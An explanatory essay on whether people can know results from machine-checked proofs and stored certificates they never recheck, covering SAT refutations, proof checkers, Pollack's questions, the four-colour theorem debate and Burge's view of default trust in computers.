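# Trust in machine-checked proofs and certificates that no human rechecks

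## Formal proofs, proof checkers and stored certificates

A formal proof is a finite list of statements in a precisely defined language. Each statement is either an axiom, which needs no proof, or follows from earlier statements by a stated rule. A rule specifies what new statement can be derived from statements of certain shapes. The best-known rule, modus ponens, derives "B" from "if A then B" and "A". The last statement in the list is the theorem. The language, axioms and rules make up a formal system. Because the rules refer only to the shapes of statements, a computer program, or a person who doesn't know what the statements mean, can check a formal proof line by line.

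A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a claimed formal proof of it, and accepts or rejects the proof. Most people encounter checkers inside proof assistants, which are larger software packages for writing formal proofs, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. Mathematicians use them for theorems whose ordinary proofs are too long or intricate for referees to be sure of, and engineers use them to establish properties of processors, compilers and cryptographic code. Once the checker has accepted a proof, people usually keep the result and build on it without reading the proof or running the checker again. Whether they know that the result is true, and what their trust in it is based on, are questions about both software and knowledge.

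Hardly anyone types out a formal proof in full. Users of a proof assistant write a script of instructions for finding one. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) points out that the script is not itself a formal proof. It may call on search programs, known as tactics, that try many routes and fail on most of them. Proof assistants therefore separate finding a proof from checking it. In Lean, every tactic has to produce a piece of formal proof, which then goes to the kernel, the small part of the program that alone decides whether a step is valid. A faulty tactic can waste the user's time, but it cannot get an invalid step past a correct kernel.

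### A refutation in three lines

Take two statements, x and y, each either true or false, and four claims about them. "Or" here allows both sides to be true.

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Logicians call each of these a clause. The four clauses cannot all be true, and with only two variables we can show this by trying every case. If x and y are both true, clause 4 fails. If x is true and y is false, clause 3 fails. If x is false and y is true, clause 2 fails. If both are false, clause 1 fails. But the number of cases doubles with each added variable, reaching about 10^30 at 100 variables, so larger problems call for an argument that doesn't try every case.

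The argument needs a single rule, resolution. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) gives it in this form: from "C or x" and "not x or D", derive "C or D", where C and D stand for whatever else the two clauses contain. The rule is safe because x has to be one or the other. If x is false, the first clause can only be true through C, and if x is true, the second can only be true through D. The rule works in the same way for y. Three applications finish the job:

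| Line | Clause | Derived from |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | x | 1 and 2 |
| 6 | not x | 3 and 4 |
| 7 | (empty) | 5 and 6 |

Clause 1 contains y and clause 2 contains "not y". Removing both and joining what remains gives "x or x", or simply x, which is line 5. Line 6, "not x", comes from clauses 3 and 4 in the same way. Removing x and "not x" from these two lines leaves the empty clause, which is line 7. A clause is true only when at least one of its parts is true, so the empty clause, which has no parts, cannot be true. Because it follows from clauses 1 to 4, those clauses cannot all be true together. A proof checker does no more than carry out these same steps.

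If line 6 named clauses 2 and 4 as its source, a checker would reject the list at that line, because resolving those clauses on x gives "not y" and the line contains "not x". The rejection would show only that this list fails to prove the four clauses contradictory, not that they can all be true together.

A SAT solver (short for "satisfiability") is a program that looks for values that make a set of clauses true. Its "satisfiable" answers are easier to check than its "unsatisfiable" ones. If we drop clause 4, a solver can answer "satisfiable" and give the values x = true, y = true, which anyone can substitute into the remaining three clauses. With clause 4 included, the answer is "unsatisfiable", and Philipp (2026) observes in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that this answer alone leaves nothing to inspect. Solvers are therefore made to output a proof as well. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge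 UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), resolution proofs like the one above were the first SAT solver proofs that a separate program could check. Later formats put more into each line. Philipp uses the same four clauses to explain one of them, LRAT, in which two steps are enough. The first adds x, citing clauses 1 and 2, and the second adds the empty clause, citing the new clause and then clauses 3 and 4. The same fact can have many proofs, and a checker built for one format may be unable to read another.

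### Certificate, record and cached result

If a company's computer has done this work and someone looks for the result a year later, the files may hold one of several things.

If lines 5 to 7 are stored with the four clauses, together they form a certificate, which is stored data from which a checker can establish the result again. Anyone who has the certificate can repeat the check by hand or with a different program, regardless of who wrote the lines or whether the solver that produced them was any good. If someone tampers with the file, the checker will probably reject it. If the altered lines still pass a correct checker, they form a valid proof, whatever the intentions behind them. The clauses must be stored too, because a refutation is useless if nobody can identify the clauses it refutes. An overseer, meaning a person who must decide whether to rely on the result without rechecking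 it, benefits from the certificate even without reading it, because someone else can use it to settle a later doubt.

Or the files may hold only a one-sentence record of a check: "unsatisfiable, accepted by checker version 1.2 on 3 March". An overseer can learn from it which program ran and when, and can find out whether version 1.2 has a known fault, but cannot re-check the result. If the sentence is forged or mistyped, nothing in it will show this, and as written it does not even identify the four clauses. A digital signature would help with forgery, since it ties the sentence to whoever holds the signing key, but it would not supply any of the proof. When another researcher suggested using cryptography to certify that some proof tool had checked a theorem, Pollack objected that a checker can accept a theorem only by checking a proof of it.

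For some important results, only a record of the check survives, mostly because certificates can be enormous. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) describes the formalization of the empty-hexagon problem, which asks how many points in the plane are enough to force an empty convex hexagon among them. The team that formalized it ran SAT solvers, passed each certificate to a checker as the solver produced it, stored none of them, and entered the checker's verdicts into Lean as axioms. A sceptical reader therefore has to repeat the whole computation. When Szeider solved the problem again, the certificates came to 174 terabytes.

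The remaining possibility is a cached result, which a proof assistant loads as already proved. If the refutation is stored in a library under the name "four_clauses" and a later proof cites it, the software looks up the name without going through lines 5 to 7 again. Large libraries would be unusable without caching. *What is a formal proof?* (2016), a post on the blog Mathematics and Computation, calls the contents of Rocq's compiled files "half-digested stuff" and describes the files as a way to speed up loading. It says that people who want someone else's proofs download the source and compile it themselves.

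Some cached results contain a certificate and others don't. Lean's compiled files normally contain the proofs, and The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a tool, lean4checker, that replays them through the kernel. To save time, users can tell it to check some modules and assume that others are correct. Szeider's software can store a result with or without its certificate. One mode copies the text of the SAT certificate into the compiled modules, so that a later reader can check it again. The other reads the certificate while the solver is still running and keeps none of it, leaving a named Lean theorem that other proofs can cite. To someone citing it, this theorem looks much like one from the first mode, but nobody can rebuild it without solving the problem again.

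An overseer can easily check what a cached result depends on. Lean shows double blue tick marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. That acceptance is conditional on the imported files being correct, so the ticks appear even when an imported lemma has a gap where its proof should be. An overseer who sees only the ticks may therefore think more has been proved than actually has. A separate command lists the axioms behind the theorem and shows any such gap as sorryAx.

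### Pollack's two questions

The discussion so far has concerned whether a list of steps obeys the rules. Pollack's paper starts from a broader problem, in which someone hands over computer files and claims that they contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's last theorem, the statement that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Pollack splits the question of how the files could give anyone a reason to believe the theorem into two parts.

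A machine can check whether a proof is a derivation in the stated formal system, but believing its answer means trusting the checking program, the compiler that translated it, the operating system and the hardware. Pollack proposes that a doubter read the program of a very simple checker instead of the proof. Such a checker does no searching and only confirms that each step follows by a stated rule. This is feasible because the checker remains simple no matter how long the proof is, as Pollack (1998) noted in *computer proofs*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. The checker for the example above needs one rule, and would be the same program if the refutation ran to a billion lines.

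No machine can settle whether the statement a formal proof derives is the claimed theorem, because the claim is a thought in somebody's head or a sentence in English. A human reader has to compare the two. The reader can skip the lemmas, since the checker has verified them, but has to read the formal statement, any outstanding assumptions, and the definitions the statement uses, along with the definitions behind those. Even this relies a little on software, because the file is too long to search by eye and a program has to list the assumptions.

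The refutation can pass the first question but fail the second. Let x mean "the door is locked" and y mean "the alarm is on", and suppose an engineer wants to show that no state of the building meets four requirements at once. The fourth requirement should have read "the door is unlocked, or the alarm is off, or the guard is present", but the engineer left out the guard. Lines 5 to 7 are still a valid derivation, but the real requirements can all hold together when the door is locked, the alarm is on and the guard is present.

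People who formalize proofs tend to worry more about what the formal statement means than about whether its proof is valid. *The formal verification of the ctm approach to forcing* (2022), which reports a large formalization in set theory, discusses Pollack's problem and identifies the definitions leading up to the main theorems as the weakest link. The formalization therefore collects the steps from the basic concepts to those theorems in one file, so that readers know where to start. The Lean Language Reference likewise tells users to distinguish the validity of a proof from the meaning of its statement.

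### Knowledge, justification and defeaters

A person knows a claim when it is true, they believe it, their belief is justified, and they are not right by accident. A correct guess is not knowledge, because it lacks justification. Philosophers disagree about how to state the last condition, but an example shows why it is needed. Suppose a careless clerk stamps "unsatisfiable" on every file, and an overseer with no reason to be suspicious reads the stamp on the one file where it is correct. The overseer has a true belief and a fair reason for it, but does not know that the stamp is correct.

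A justification is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold: evidence, an argument, or a source the believer has grounds to trust. Justification comes in degrees, and a false belief can be justified. A proof can justify belief in a theorem, but *Why do we believe theorems?* (2014), a paper on the role of proofs in convincing people, notes that in many cases a particular mathematician has no access to the proof.

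A justification is a priori when it comes from reasoning alone, without support from observation or experiment. It is still a priori if experience was needed to learn the meaning of a word such as "or". Working through lines 5 to 7 by hand is a clear example. Reading "accepted by checker version 1.2" on a screen seems different, since the reader is relying on how a machine behaved on a particular day. Pollack had hoped to reduce belief in a machine-checked proof to the same psychological and philosophical issues as belief in an ordinary one, but conceded that the attempt falls short here because trust in the hardware depends on empirical knowledge of the physical world. Philosophers have argued over how much that matters since a computer helped to prove the four-colour theorem in the 1970s.

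A defeater is new information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. It may give a reason to think the claim is false, as when someone finds values that make all the clauses in a supposedly unsatisfiable set true. It may also undermine the support for the claim without suggesting that the claim is false. A notice that version 1.2 sometimes accepts invalid steps doesn't show that the four clauses are satisfiable, but it makes the record of 3 March much weaker evidence that they aren't. Someone who kept the certificate can check it with a sound checker within the hour, but someone who kept only the record has to find a new proof or accept the doubt.

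### The overseer's position

*Formal proof and trust* lists some of the things people do once they trust a proof, such as publishing a paper, starting a new line of research, or building a physical object that they expect to work in a particular way. The person making such a decision often could not follow the proof and has no time to learn how. For example, a manager may have to approve a change to a company network. The security team has turned the question "can an outsider reach the payroll server?" into several million clauses, and a solver has found them unsatisfiable, which is supposed to mean that no attack path exists. The manager has only one line in a log to go on and little time before the decision is due.

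Automation is making this position more common. In Philipp's system, AI agents write all the code and proofs, and a human reviews the specifications, which are formal statements of what the software should do. Nobody reads the proofs. The human works on Pollack's question about meaning and leaves the question about derivations to verified checkers, which have accepted 15,662 certificates for one family of problems alone. The system at least keeps a list of what is still taken on trust. The manager with the log line may have no such list, and may not know whether a certificate exists or who compared the clauses with the actual network. They could ask, which would take less time than a re-check. If they withhold approval until somebody has re-checked everything, the old configuration stays in service in the meantime, with whatever holes it has.

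## Can an unread machine check give mathematical knowledge?

The manager with the log line is in roughly the position that mathematicians were in after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. The computer's part of the proof was too long for anyone to read, so people had to decide what the computer's success entitled them to believe. The debate that followed often confused separate things. A person can know that a theorem is true without knowing it a priori, and can know it a priori without understanding why it is true. Few of the philosophers involved doubted that Appel and Haken's result was knowledge. They mostly disagreed about whether it was a priori, while many mathematicians were unhappy that they didn't understand why the theorem was true.

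### The four-colour theorem

By the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries must have different colours. Countries that touch only at a point don't count as neighbours, and every country has to be in one piece. Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, traces the problem to 1852, when Francis Guthrie was colouring the counties of England. The barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it eleven years later. Kempe's attempt still contained key ideas of the proof that eventually worked (Quanta Magazine, 2023).

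Kempe and his successors argued by contradiction. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. This map cannot contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, we could shrink that country to a point, colour the smaller map with four colours, put the country back, and give it a colour that none of its neighbours has. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if a similar argument excludes it from the smallest five-colour map. They call a list of arrangements unavoidable if every such map would have to contain at least one of them. If every arrangement in an unavoidable list is reducible, the smallest five-colour map cannot exist, which proves the four-colour theorem.

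Kempe thought four cases were enough to prove the four colour theorem, but Appel and Haken needed well over a thousand. *When is a computer proof a proof* (Paulson, 2023) gives the number as 1,936, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey) gives it as 1,834. An assembly-language program took over a month of computer time to check that these arrangements were reducible. People also had to investigate about ten thousand cases by hand, and Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of this work. Paulson remarks that nobody seemed bothered about possible errors there, though some people may have been. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) repeats Appel's recollection of an early talk on the proof, at which listeners over forty would not believe a proof by computer and listeners under forty would not believe 700 pages of hand calculation.

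In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the theorem in Rocq, covering the whole argument, including the part that Appel and Haken had left to be checked by hand. Pollack had outlined a method for such proofs in 1997. One writes the case-checking program inside the formal system, proves that every map is four-colourable if the program accepts a certain finite list, and then has the proof checker run the program on that list. Gonthier's proof works in roughly this way and still contains an enormous calculation that nobody reads. But its readers now have to trust a general-purpose proof checker that people also use for other theorems, instead of a one-off assembly program and a great deal of hand checking.

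### A proof or an experiment?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that Appel and Haken had brought experiments into mathematics. Following the reconstruction by Secco and Pereira, with the claim about reliability as Duede and Davey put it, the argument runs as follows:

1. Mathematicians expect a proof to be convincing, surveyable (a person can look it through) and formalizable.
2. The four-colour proof is convincing and formalizable, but nobody can survey it, because checking the computer's calculations would take longer than a lifetime.
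3. People accept the calculations because they believe that carefully written programs reliably output true claims, and this belief comes from experience with machines.
4. Mathematicians therefore know the theorem only through experience, and the notion of proof has to change to make room for it.

The claim that nobody can survey the proof is ambiguous. Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko sometimes treats surveying a proof as taking it in at a glance and sometimes as checking every step. They borrow a distinction between global and local surveyability. A proof is globally surveyable if a person can see why its steps would be enough to prove the theorem, and locally surveyable if a person can go through them one at a time. The refutation of the four clauses is surveyable in both ways. The four-colour proof is surveyable globally, since anyone can learn why an unavoidable list of reducible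 arrangements would settle the matter, but not locally.

Most readers of ordinary mathematics haven't gone through every step either. Paulson observes that doing mathematics today means trusting tens of thousands of pages of other people's work. A mathematician who cites the four-colour theorem has repeated neither the ten thousand hand investigations nor the machine's calculations. If knowledge were empirical whenever someone hadn't personally checked each step, much of what every mathematician knows would be empirical, and would have been so before computers. Tymoczko's argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about reliability.

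Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the verification of a proof. If a computer uses the same methods of proof as people do, it produces a proof in the old sense. A worry about a programming error is a worry about whether the proof is correct, and we have the same worry when a good mathematician produces a proof that we can't follow. Teller seems right about the word "proof", and this undercuts Tymoczko's conclusion that the notion has to change. It doesn't refute the rest of the argument, because Tymoczko could agree that the computer contains an ordinary proof and still say that people know it exists only through experience.

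Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also writing in 1980, accepted that Appel and Haken's proof has an empirical element but denied that this was new. In their view, calculation has empirical aspects whether a person or a machine does it, and a proof may rest partly on empirical grounds. A clerk who adds a long column of figures, for example, relies on having copied them correctly. Their reply removes the contrast between Appel and Haken's proof and earlier ones, but it also extends Tymoczko's conclusion about knowledge to a great many older theorems.

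The possibility of error is also poor evidence that knowledge is empirical, because people make mistakes even in pure reasoning, which involves no experiments. In *The epistemological status of computer-assisted proofs*, McEvoy (2008) rejects four reasons philosophers have given for calling computer-assisted proofs a posteriori, including the possibility of error. *Computers as a source of a posteriori knowledge in mathematics* argues that McEvoy's defence fails.

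Paulson denies that mathematics has become empirical. He points out that extensive calculations support the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, yet nobody accepts them as a proof. Those calculations test many instances of a general claim and leave others untested, whereas Appel and Haken's program dealt with every arrangement on a list that covers all maps. But Tymoczko asked how we know that the program did this correctly, and Paulson's example doesn't help answer that.

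### Knowledge without the a priori

Even if Tymoczko is right about the empirical element, people may still know the theorem, and he did not deny that they do. Dag Prawitz, a logician who works on the theory of proofs, agreed in 2008 that a theorem established only by relying on a computer is known a posteriori. He added that a computer's report of having found a proof may deserve more trust than a person's. Appel made a similar point when he called such a proof "easily replicable". Readers who doubt it can write their own program, enter the same data and see whether the results agree.

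Empirical justification can be very strong. People know the boiling point of water empirically, and a person who learns from a competent check that a theorem is true can also satisfy every condition for knowledge. Such knowledge is enough for most practical decisions.

Michael Rabin devised a test for very large prime numbers that uses random choices and has an extremely small probability of error. Fallis (2004), in *What Do Mathematicians Want*, notes that mathematicians will not use such probabilistic proofs to establish their claims, even when the methods are reliable. Fallis also cites several philosophers who hold that deductive proof is not the only way to acquire mathematical knowledge. The refusal may therefore reflect what mathematicians want from a proof more than what they can know.

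Pollack has a different objection to probabilistic proofs, and it matters more for stored results. Someone who tosses the coins can have excellent evidence for the outcome, but a written trace of the test won't convince anyone else, because the writer could have invented tosses that gave the desired answer. Unlike the refutation of the four clauses, such a trace requires the reader to trust whoever wrote it.

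### Belief through reading and use

The computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis attacked machine-made proofs on different grounds in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), published the same year as Tymoczko's paper. Their target was program verification, the attempt to prove that a piece of software does what its specification requires. They held that a proof on its own convinces hardly anyone. A mathematician with a new proof explains it to colleagues, circulates a draft and then submits it to referees. Readers who believe it restate it in their own terms, use its result as a lemma in other proofs, generalize it and connect it with other parts of mathematics. In their view, confidence grows with each of these steps and with new proofs of the same theorem. Gauss found at least half a dozen proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about remainders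 of square numbers, and by 1979 there were over fifty.

They argued that long formal verifications cannot go through any of this, because nobody can read them in any useful sense or explain them to a colleague. On their view, people have to believe them "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all".

De Millo and colleagues give mixed evidence of how well the process they describe finds mistakes. Kempe's flawed proof survived it for eleven years. In another of their examples, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's, though each had every reason to look for one. The Japanese group withdrew to reconsider only after a third group produced another proof, which supported the Americans. De Millo and colleagues conclude that a proof by itself does little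 to raise confidence in a theorem. One can also conclude that expert readers are bad at finding errors in long symbolic calculations, which is what proof checkers do best.

Pollack agreed with them that mathematical belief depends on social mechanisms, but "completely" disagreed about blind faith. Independent checking allows those mechanisms to operate, because people can read a simple checker, argue about it and referee it as they would a paper, and they can run somebody else's checker on the same proof. He also expected communities to build shared libraries, whose wide use would give people confidence in the definitions as well as the theorems. As he expected, people who write proofs in Lean or Isabelle now constantly cite library results, and restate or generalize them when they don't fit. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) likewise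 accept that proofs and programs are social products and deny that formal verification conflicts with this.

Reuse supports the definitions and the checker more directly than it supports each stored proof. People tend to notice a bad definition when they use it, because they can't prove something obvious or can prove something absurd. An invalid step inside an old proof may stay hidden much longer, since later proofs cite the result by name without rechecking the step.

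It gives least support to one-off results, such as the manager's several million clauses about a payroll server. Nobody will generalize them, teach them or find a second proof for pleasure. Other people's use of the same checker gives some reason to trust its verdict, but it gives none for thinking that the security team described the network correctly. So the complaint of De Millo and colleagues keeps much of its force for individual verified programs and systems, which were their actual target, and loses most of it for a busy mathematical library. The paper still divides people. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach*, reports that when Harry Lewis, a Harvard computer scientist, selected it for a collection of 46 classic papers, a colleague complained of the overreach in the title. (James Fetzer's later attack on program verification, which concerned the difference between a program and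 the physical machine that runs it, is a separate argument.)

### Trusting a computer by default

Tymoczko, Detlefsen and Luker assumed that someone who relies on a computer needs evidence that computers are reliable. Tyler Burge denied this in 1998. He had earlier argued that we may rely on what other people say without first checking that they are reliable, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Tyler Burge* describes his work on computer-aided proof as an extension of that view.

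Duede and Davey illustrate the idea with memory. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof wonders whether she has already proved some lemma, remembers that she has, and carries on. She infers the next step from the lemma, and memory merely keeps the lemma available (Burge calls such a process "purely preservative", as Malmgren explains in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony*). She isn't doing an experiment on her brain, and she may rely on her memory without testing it first. Her argument doesn't include the premise "my memory is reliable" either. If it did, mathematical papers would include claims about their authors' memories.

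Burge's argument can then be set out in the same way as Tymoczko's:

1. Anyone who reasons has to rely on resources such as memory, and this does not make the resulting knowledge empirical.
2. People are entitled to believe what such a resource for reasoning presents as true, unless they have a reason to doubt it.
3. A computer that carries out a person's own reasoning is a resource of this kind.
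4. Appel and Haken were therefore entitled a priori to accept the printout, without first proving that the computer was reliable.

Appel and Haken would have lost their entitlement to believe the theorem on the strength of that run if they had learned that the computer was malfunctioning. But that doesn't mean the absence of such news was one of their premises. Similarly, the mathematician would stop relying on her memory if a doctor told her that she had been delirious all morning, but she doesn't use the absence of such a report as a premise.

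The likeness between computers and memory is the easiest part to doubt. Nobody can reason at any length without memory, and even a test of memory requires remembering the earlier questions, but people can reason perfectly well without a computer. Duede and Davey also accept that Appel and Haken had to test their program extensively, but they say the tests only established that the machine could do the reasoning, and that the reasoning itself was then the ground for the theorem. Similarly, a teacher tests a child who is learning to multiply, but the tests don't turn the child's later multiplication into empirical knowledge. That seems a fair defence of the child, but a teacher who writes down the child's answer without working it out is in a different position, and the overseer resembles that teacher.

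Pollack had reached the opposite conclusion from Burge the year before. He granted that people who read an ordinary proof also depend on a physical system, since their nervous system must recognize symbols consistently and keep the last few lines in mind. But he gave two reasons for treating a computer differently. We do not yet have an empirical theory of how people think, so belief in an ordinary proof cannot depend on one. And the failure of such a theory could not refute the experience of understanding, because that experience is subjective. Trust in the hardware rests on physics, which experiments could contradict. Pollack called it paradoxical that we should ask for more justification when we believe a proof indirectly than when we read it ourselves.

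He thinks verifying the hardware and the compiler would not help, because that verification would itself be a formal proof too long to read. Believing it would require a trusted proof checker, and whether a proof checker can be trusted is the original question.

Pollack's point about the missing theory of thought looks weak. If neuroscientists completed such a theory, it would be strange to say that this made everyone's knowledge of arithmetic empirical. Pollack's other reason is better, but it more clearly supports a difference in how people can investigate brains and computers than a difference in what their beliefs rest on. Burge treats the two cases more consistently, provided that the computer really is doing the believer's own reasoning.

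The two views imply different behavior for an overseer at first and similar behavior later. If the justification is empirical, facts about the checker and the machine are part of the evidence, and somebody should collect them before the overseer relies on the result. If Burge is right, the overseer may trust the result at first but has to respond to any reason for doubt that turns up. An overseer who doesn't know which checker ran could read a warning about it without realizing that it applied. Both views therefore give a reason to keep the checker's name and version with the result.

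### Opaque systems and transparent checkers

Burge's argument does not extend to every reliable source. He considers a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody else can follow. If the genius has always been right, that record gives us inductive grounds for believing the next announcement. But we lack the default entitlement that Appel and Haken had, because we don't understand the genius's reasoning.

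Duede and Davey apply this to modern AI systems. They call a computation mathematically transparent to its users if, at each point, they could in principle say which step the machine is carrying out and how. For example, Appel and Haken could say that the computer had reached basic map number 734 and was at a particular stage of checking it. This requires users to know the procedure and be able to see how the program's code carries it out.

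Suppose a mathematician trains a neural network to classify graphs (networks of points and lines, which can represent maps) as four-colourable or not, and it has never made a mistake on graphs outside its training set. The mathematician runs it on Appel and Haken's 1,834 cases, and it classifies them all as four-colourable. Nobody can say what procedure it used. Duede and Davey hold that the mathematician now has a strong inductive reason to believe the four-colour theorem, but no a priori warrant. They say of the similar case of the genius that an inductive warrant does not amount to mathematical knowledge. This use of "knowledge" is stricter than the one Fallis reports some philosophers defending, and someone who rejects it can still accept that the mathematician has no a priori warrant.

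The situation changes if the AI system produces a formal proof and a transparent checker accepts it. The checker goes through the stored proof as a person would, and its users understand how it works. By Burge's argument, they may trust its verdict by default. They thus come to know a priori that there is a correct proof, and so that the theorem is true, even though nobody understands how the system found the proof and nobody could read it. The AI system only has to supply the proof. If it merely announces that it has found one, the checker has nothing to go through, and the system's past record is again the only support for the theorem.

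Duede and Davey mistakenly describe Appel and Haken's program as checking that 1,834 graphs were four-colourable. It had to check that the arrangements were reducible, which is a different and more demanding property. The mistake doesn't undermine their argument, since people can describe a test for reducibility step by step too. But it shows that a program can be transparent to the people who wrote it and much less so to careful readers who describe it decades later.

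### Caches and fast arithmetic

The checker for the four clauses easily meets Duede and Davey's condition. It has one rule, and anyone watching it could say which two clauses it was combining. The kernel of a working proof assistant takes shortcuts. Lean's kernel, for example, stores the results of comparisons so that it can look them up instead of repeating the work. The official definition of whole numbers builds them up from zero by repeatedly adding one, and anyone who multiplied two twenty-digit numbers that way would never finish, so the kernel uses a library for arithmetic on large numbers instead.

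A cache seems compatible with transparency. People avoid repeating work in a similar way when they number the lines of a proof and cite an earlier line, which Pollack describes as a way of sharing parts of a derivation. During a lookup the kernel isn't checking an inference, but its users can say that it is reusing the result of an earlier check. They do need the lookup to return the right result under the right assumptions. A faulty cache would lead to the same kind of mistake as remembering a lemma but forgetting that it holds only for positive numbers.

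Fast arithmetic is harder to classify. People don't multiply by counting up from zero either. They use the column method from school, and it is a theorem that this method always gives the same answer as the official definition. Pollack suggested keeping the simple definition as the official one, calculating with ordinary digits, and proving formally that the two agree. A kernel with built-in arithmetic leaves out that proof and relies on its programmers to have made the two agree. Its users may know what multiplication is supposed to do and even which method the library uses, but few of them will have read the library's code. Duede and Davey's condition requires users both to have the procedure and to be able to see how the code carries it out, and these users have only the procedure. A mistake in the code could be a soundness bug, an error that lets a checker accept a proof of something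 that does not follow from the axioms.

Some checking also involves a search. In certain formal systems, a step is valid only if two expressions reduce to the same expression, and Pollack notes that deciding this can take an infeasible amount of computation. He proposes that the first checker record the path it found, so that a second checker need only follow it and confirm that each move is legal. The second check would be far more transparent than the first, although the record might take up a prohibitive amount of space.

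Transparency is thus a matter of degree, and it also depends on the person. The developers of a kernel may be able to say what it is doing at any moment, but the manager with the log line cannot, and did not run the checker either. If "transparent to us" means transparent to somebody in the community, then the manager's justification depends on trusting those people, and the argument so far doesn't establish whether such trust is a priori. If it means transparent to the person who holds the belief, then the checker isn't transparent to most people who rely on proof assistants. They may still know that the result is true on the ordinary evidence of a well-tested checker.

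### Knowing what a proof establishes

Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord, who used Gonthier's proof to answer Tymoczko in 2007, considered what a person learns from a successful check. Like Pollack, they ask people to trust only a small, fixed checker. They also imagine someone with unlimited time, paper, ink and patience doing the check by hand. Since the check requires only following rules, they see no fundamental difference between the justification this person would gain from it and the justification an ordinary reader gains from a short proof.

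According to Arkoudas and Bringsjord, a proof establishes that its conclusion is true if its premises are. Someone who accepts Rocq's check of the four-colour theorem learns that the theorem follows from Rocq's axioms and rules. To know that the theorem is true, they also need grounds for accepting those axioms and rules. Arkoudas and Bringsjord think that people can know many mathematical axioms by direct insight, but checking a proof doesn't supply that insight.

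They also face the difficulty that some statements are too long for anyone to take in. Even an equation saying that a number equals itself becomes incomprehensible if the number has enough digits. They answer that a person can know such a statement by description, as "the proposition established by the proof I just checked", provided the description picks out exactly one proposition.

This answer works as philosophy, but it isn't much use to someone with a decision to make. An overseer who knows that the statement in file 17 is true, but has no idea what it means, can't act on that knowledge. They must first connect the description "the statement in file 17" with a claim about the world, which brings back Pollack's question about meaning. The four-colour theorem is an unusually easy case because a child can understand the statement, even though nobody can read the proof. A statement made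 up of several million clauses about a network is as unreadable as its proof.

### Truth without understanding

Gonthier's proof removed most of the remaining reasons for doubting the four-colour theorem but did little to show why four colours are enough. Thomas, who helped produce another computer-assisted proof in the 1990s, wrote that the theorem was "not yet fully understood". The geometer William Thurston thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof had little to do with doubts about the theorem and reflected a continuing desire for human understanding. He compared it to the experience of newcomers to computers who print the first 10,000 primes and then find they didn't really want the list.

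Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, make the general claim that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value. They call a proof formally correct if someone could translate it into a formal proof. They say a proof has epistemic value if it is well suited to the roles that proofs play, and should play, in the practice of mathematics.

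Correctness is not sufficient, they argue, because a correct proof may establish something that interests nobody, or establish something interesting in a way that no mathematician can understand. A program could print valid derivations indefinitely without contributing to mathematics. Mathematicians want to see how a result follows from things they already understand, and much of their best work goes into finding the right definitions.

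Weatherall and Wolfson give several reasons against necessity. No single formal system is adequate for all valuable proofs. For instance, Gerhard Gentzen proved that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, using methods that go beyond what those axioms can prove. Mathematicians also almost never settle a dispute over a new proof by formalizing it. Finally, some failed proofs have been very fruitful. Henri Poincaré's founding papers on algebraic topology, which began to appear in 1895, were full of errors, and one false claim in them led to the Poincaré conjecture and a century of important work on it. Kempe's failed proof is another example, although they don't use it, because it taught later mathematicians how to attack the problem.

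The claim about necessity is weaker than it sounds, as they partly acknowledge. They concede that an argument nobody could formalize in any system plausibly should not count as a proof. They do not expect to find a widely accepted, error-free proof of this kind, because logicians would invent a new formal system to accommodate it. Their remaining point, that mathematicians can learn a great deal from failed arguments, is true, but it gives nobody a reason to believe the conclusions of those arguments. For eleven years, people who trusted Kempe's proof held a true belief about maps on the basis of a flawed argument.

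The claim about sufficiency is more convincing if it is limited to mathematicians' purposes, which Weatherall and Wolfson use to measure value. A manager deciding about a payroll server has other purposes. A correct proof that several million clauses are unsatisfiable is exactly what the manager needs, even though the result is of no mathematical interest.

People can come to understand a proof by formalizing it. Gonthier has described formal proof as a tool that both guards against mistakes and compels its users to understand why a proof works. Someone who later receives only the verdict doesn't gain that understanding. This may not matter when the decision is made, but it matters when something changes. If the company adds a second connection to its network, a security engineer who understood why no attack path existed might see at once whether the new connection opens one, while the manager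 who knows only that the old clauses were unsatisfiable has to ask for another run.

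## Stored results as memory, testimony or instrument reading

Burge's 1998 argument for trusting a computer by default was about people who had run a program they understood. Most people who rely on a machine-checked result didn't run the program themselves but found the result in a store. Andrzej Pelc describes an idealized store in *Why do we believe theorems?*. In his scheme, journals require authors to attach a short formal proof of every theorem, and an editor's assistant feeds the proofs to a public checking program. A theorem that passes gets a number when the paper appears, and its proof goes into a central archive. Later authors can cite the theorem by number as a single step, and the program confirms that their wording matches the archived wording exactly. Someone who needs an obscure theorem from another field can then use it without opening the proof. Pelc thought nobody could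 build such an archive for deep theorems, because nobody had shown that their formal proofs are short enough to write down. Existing proof libraries work in much the same way for the theorems that people have formalized.

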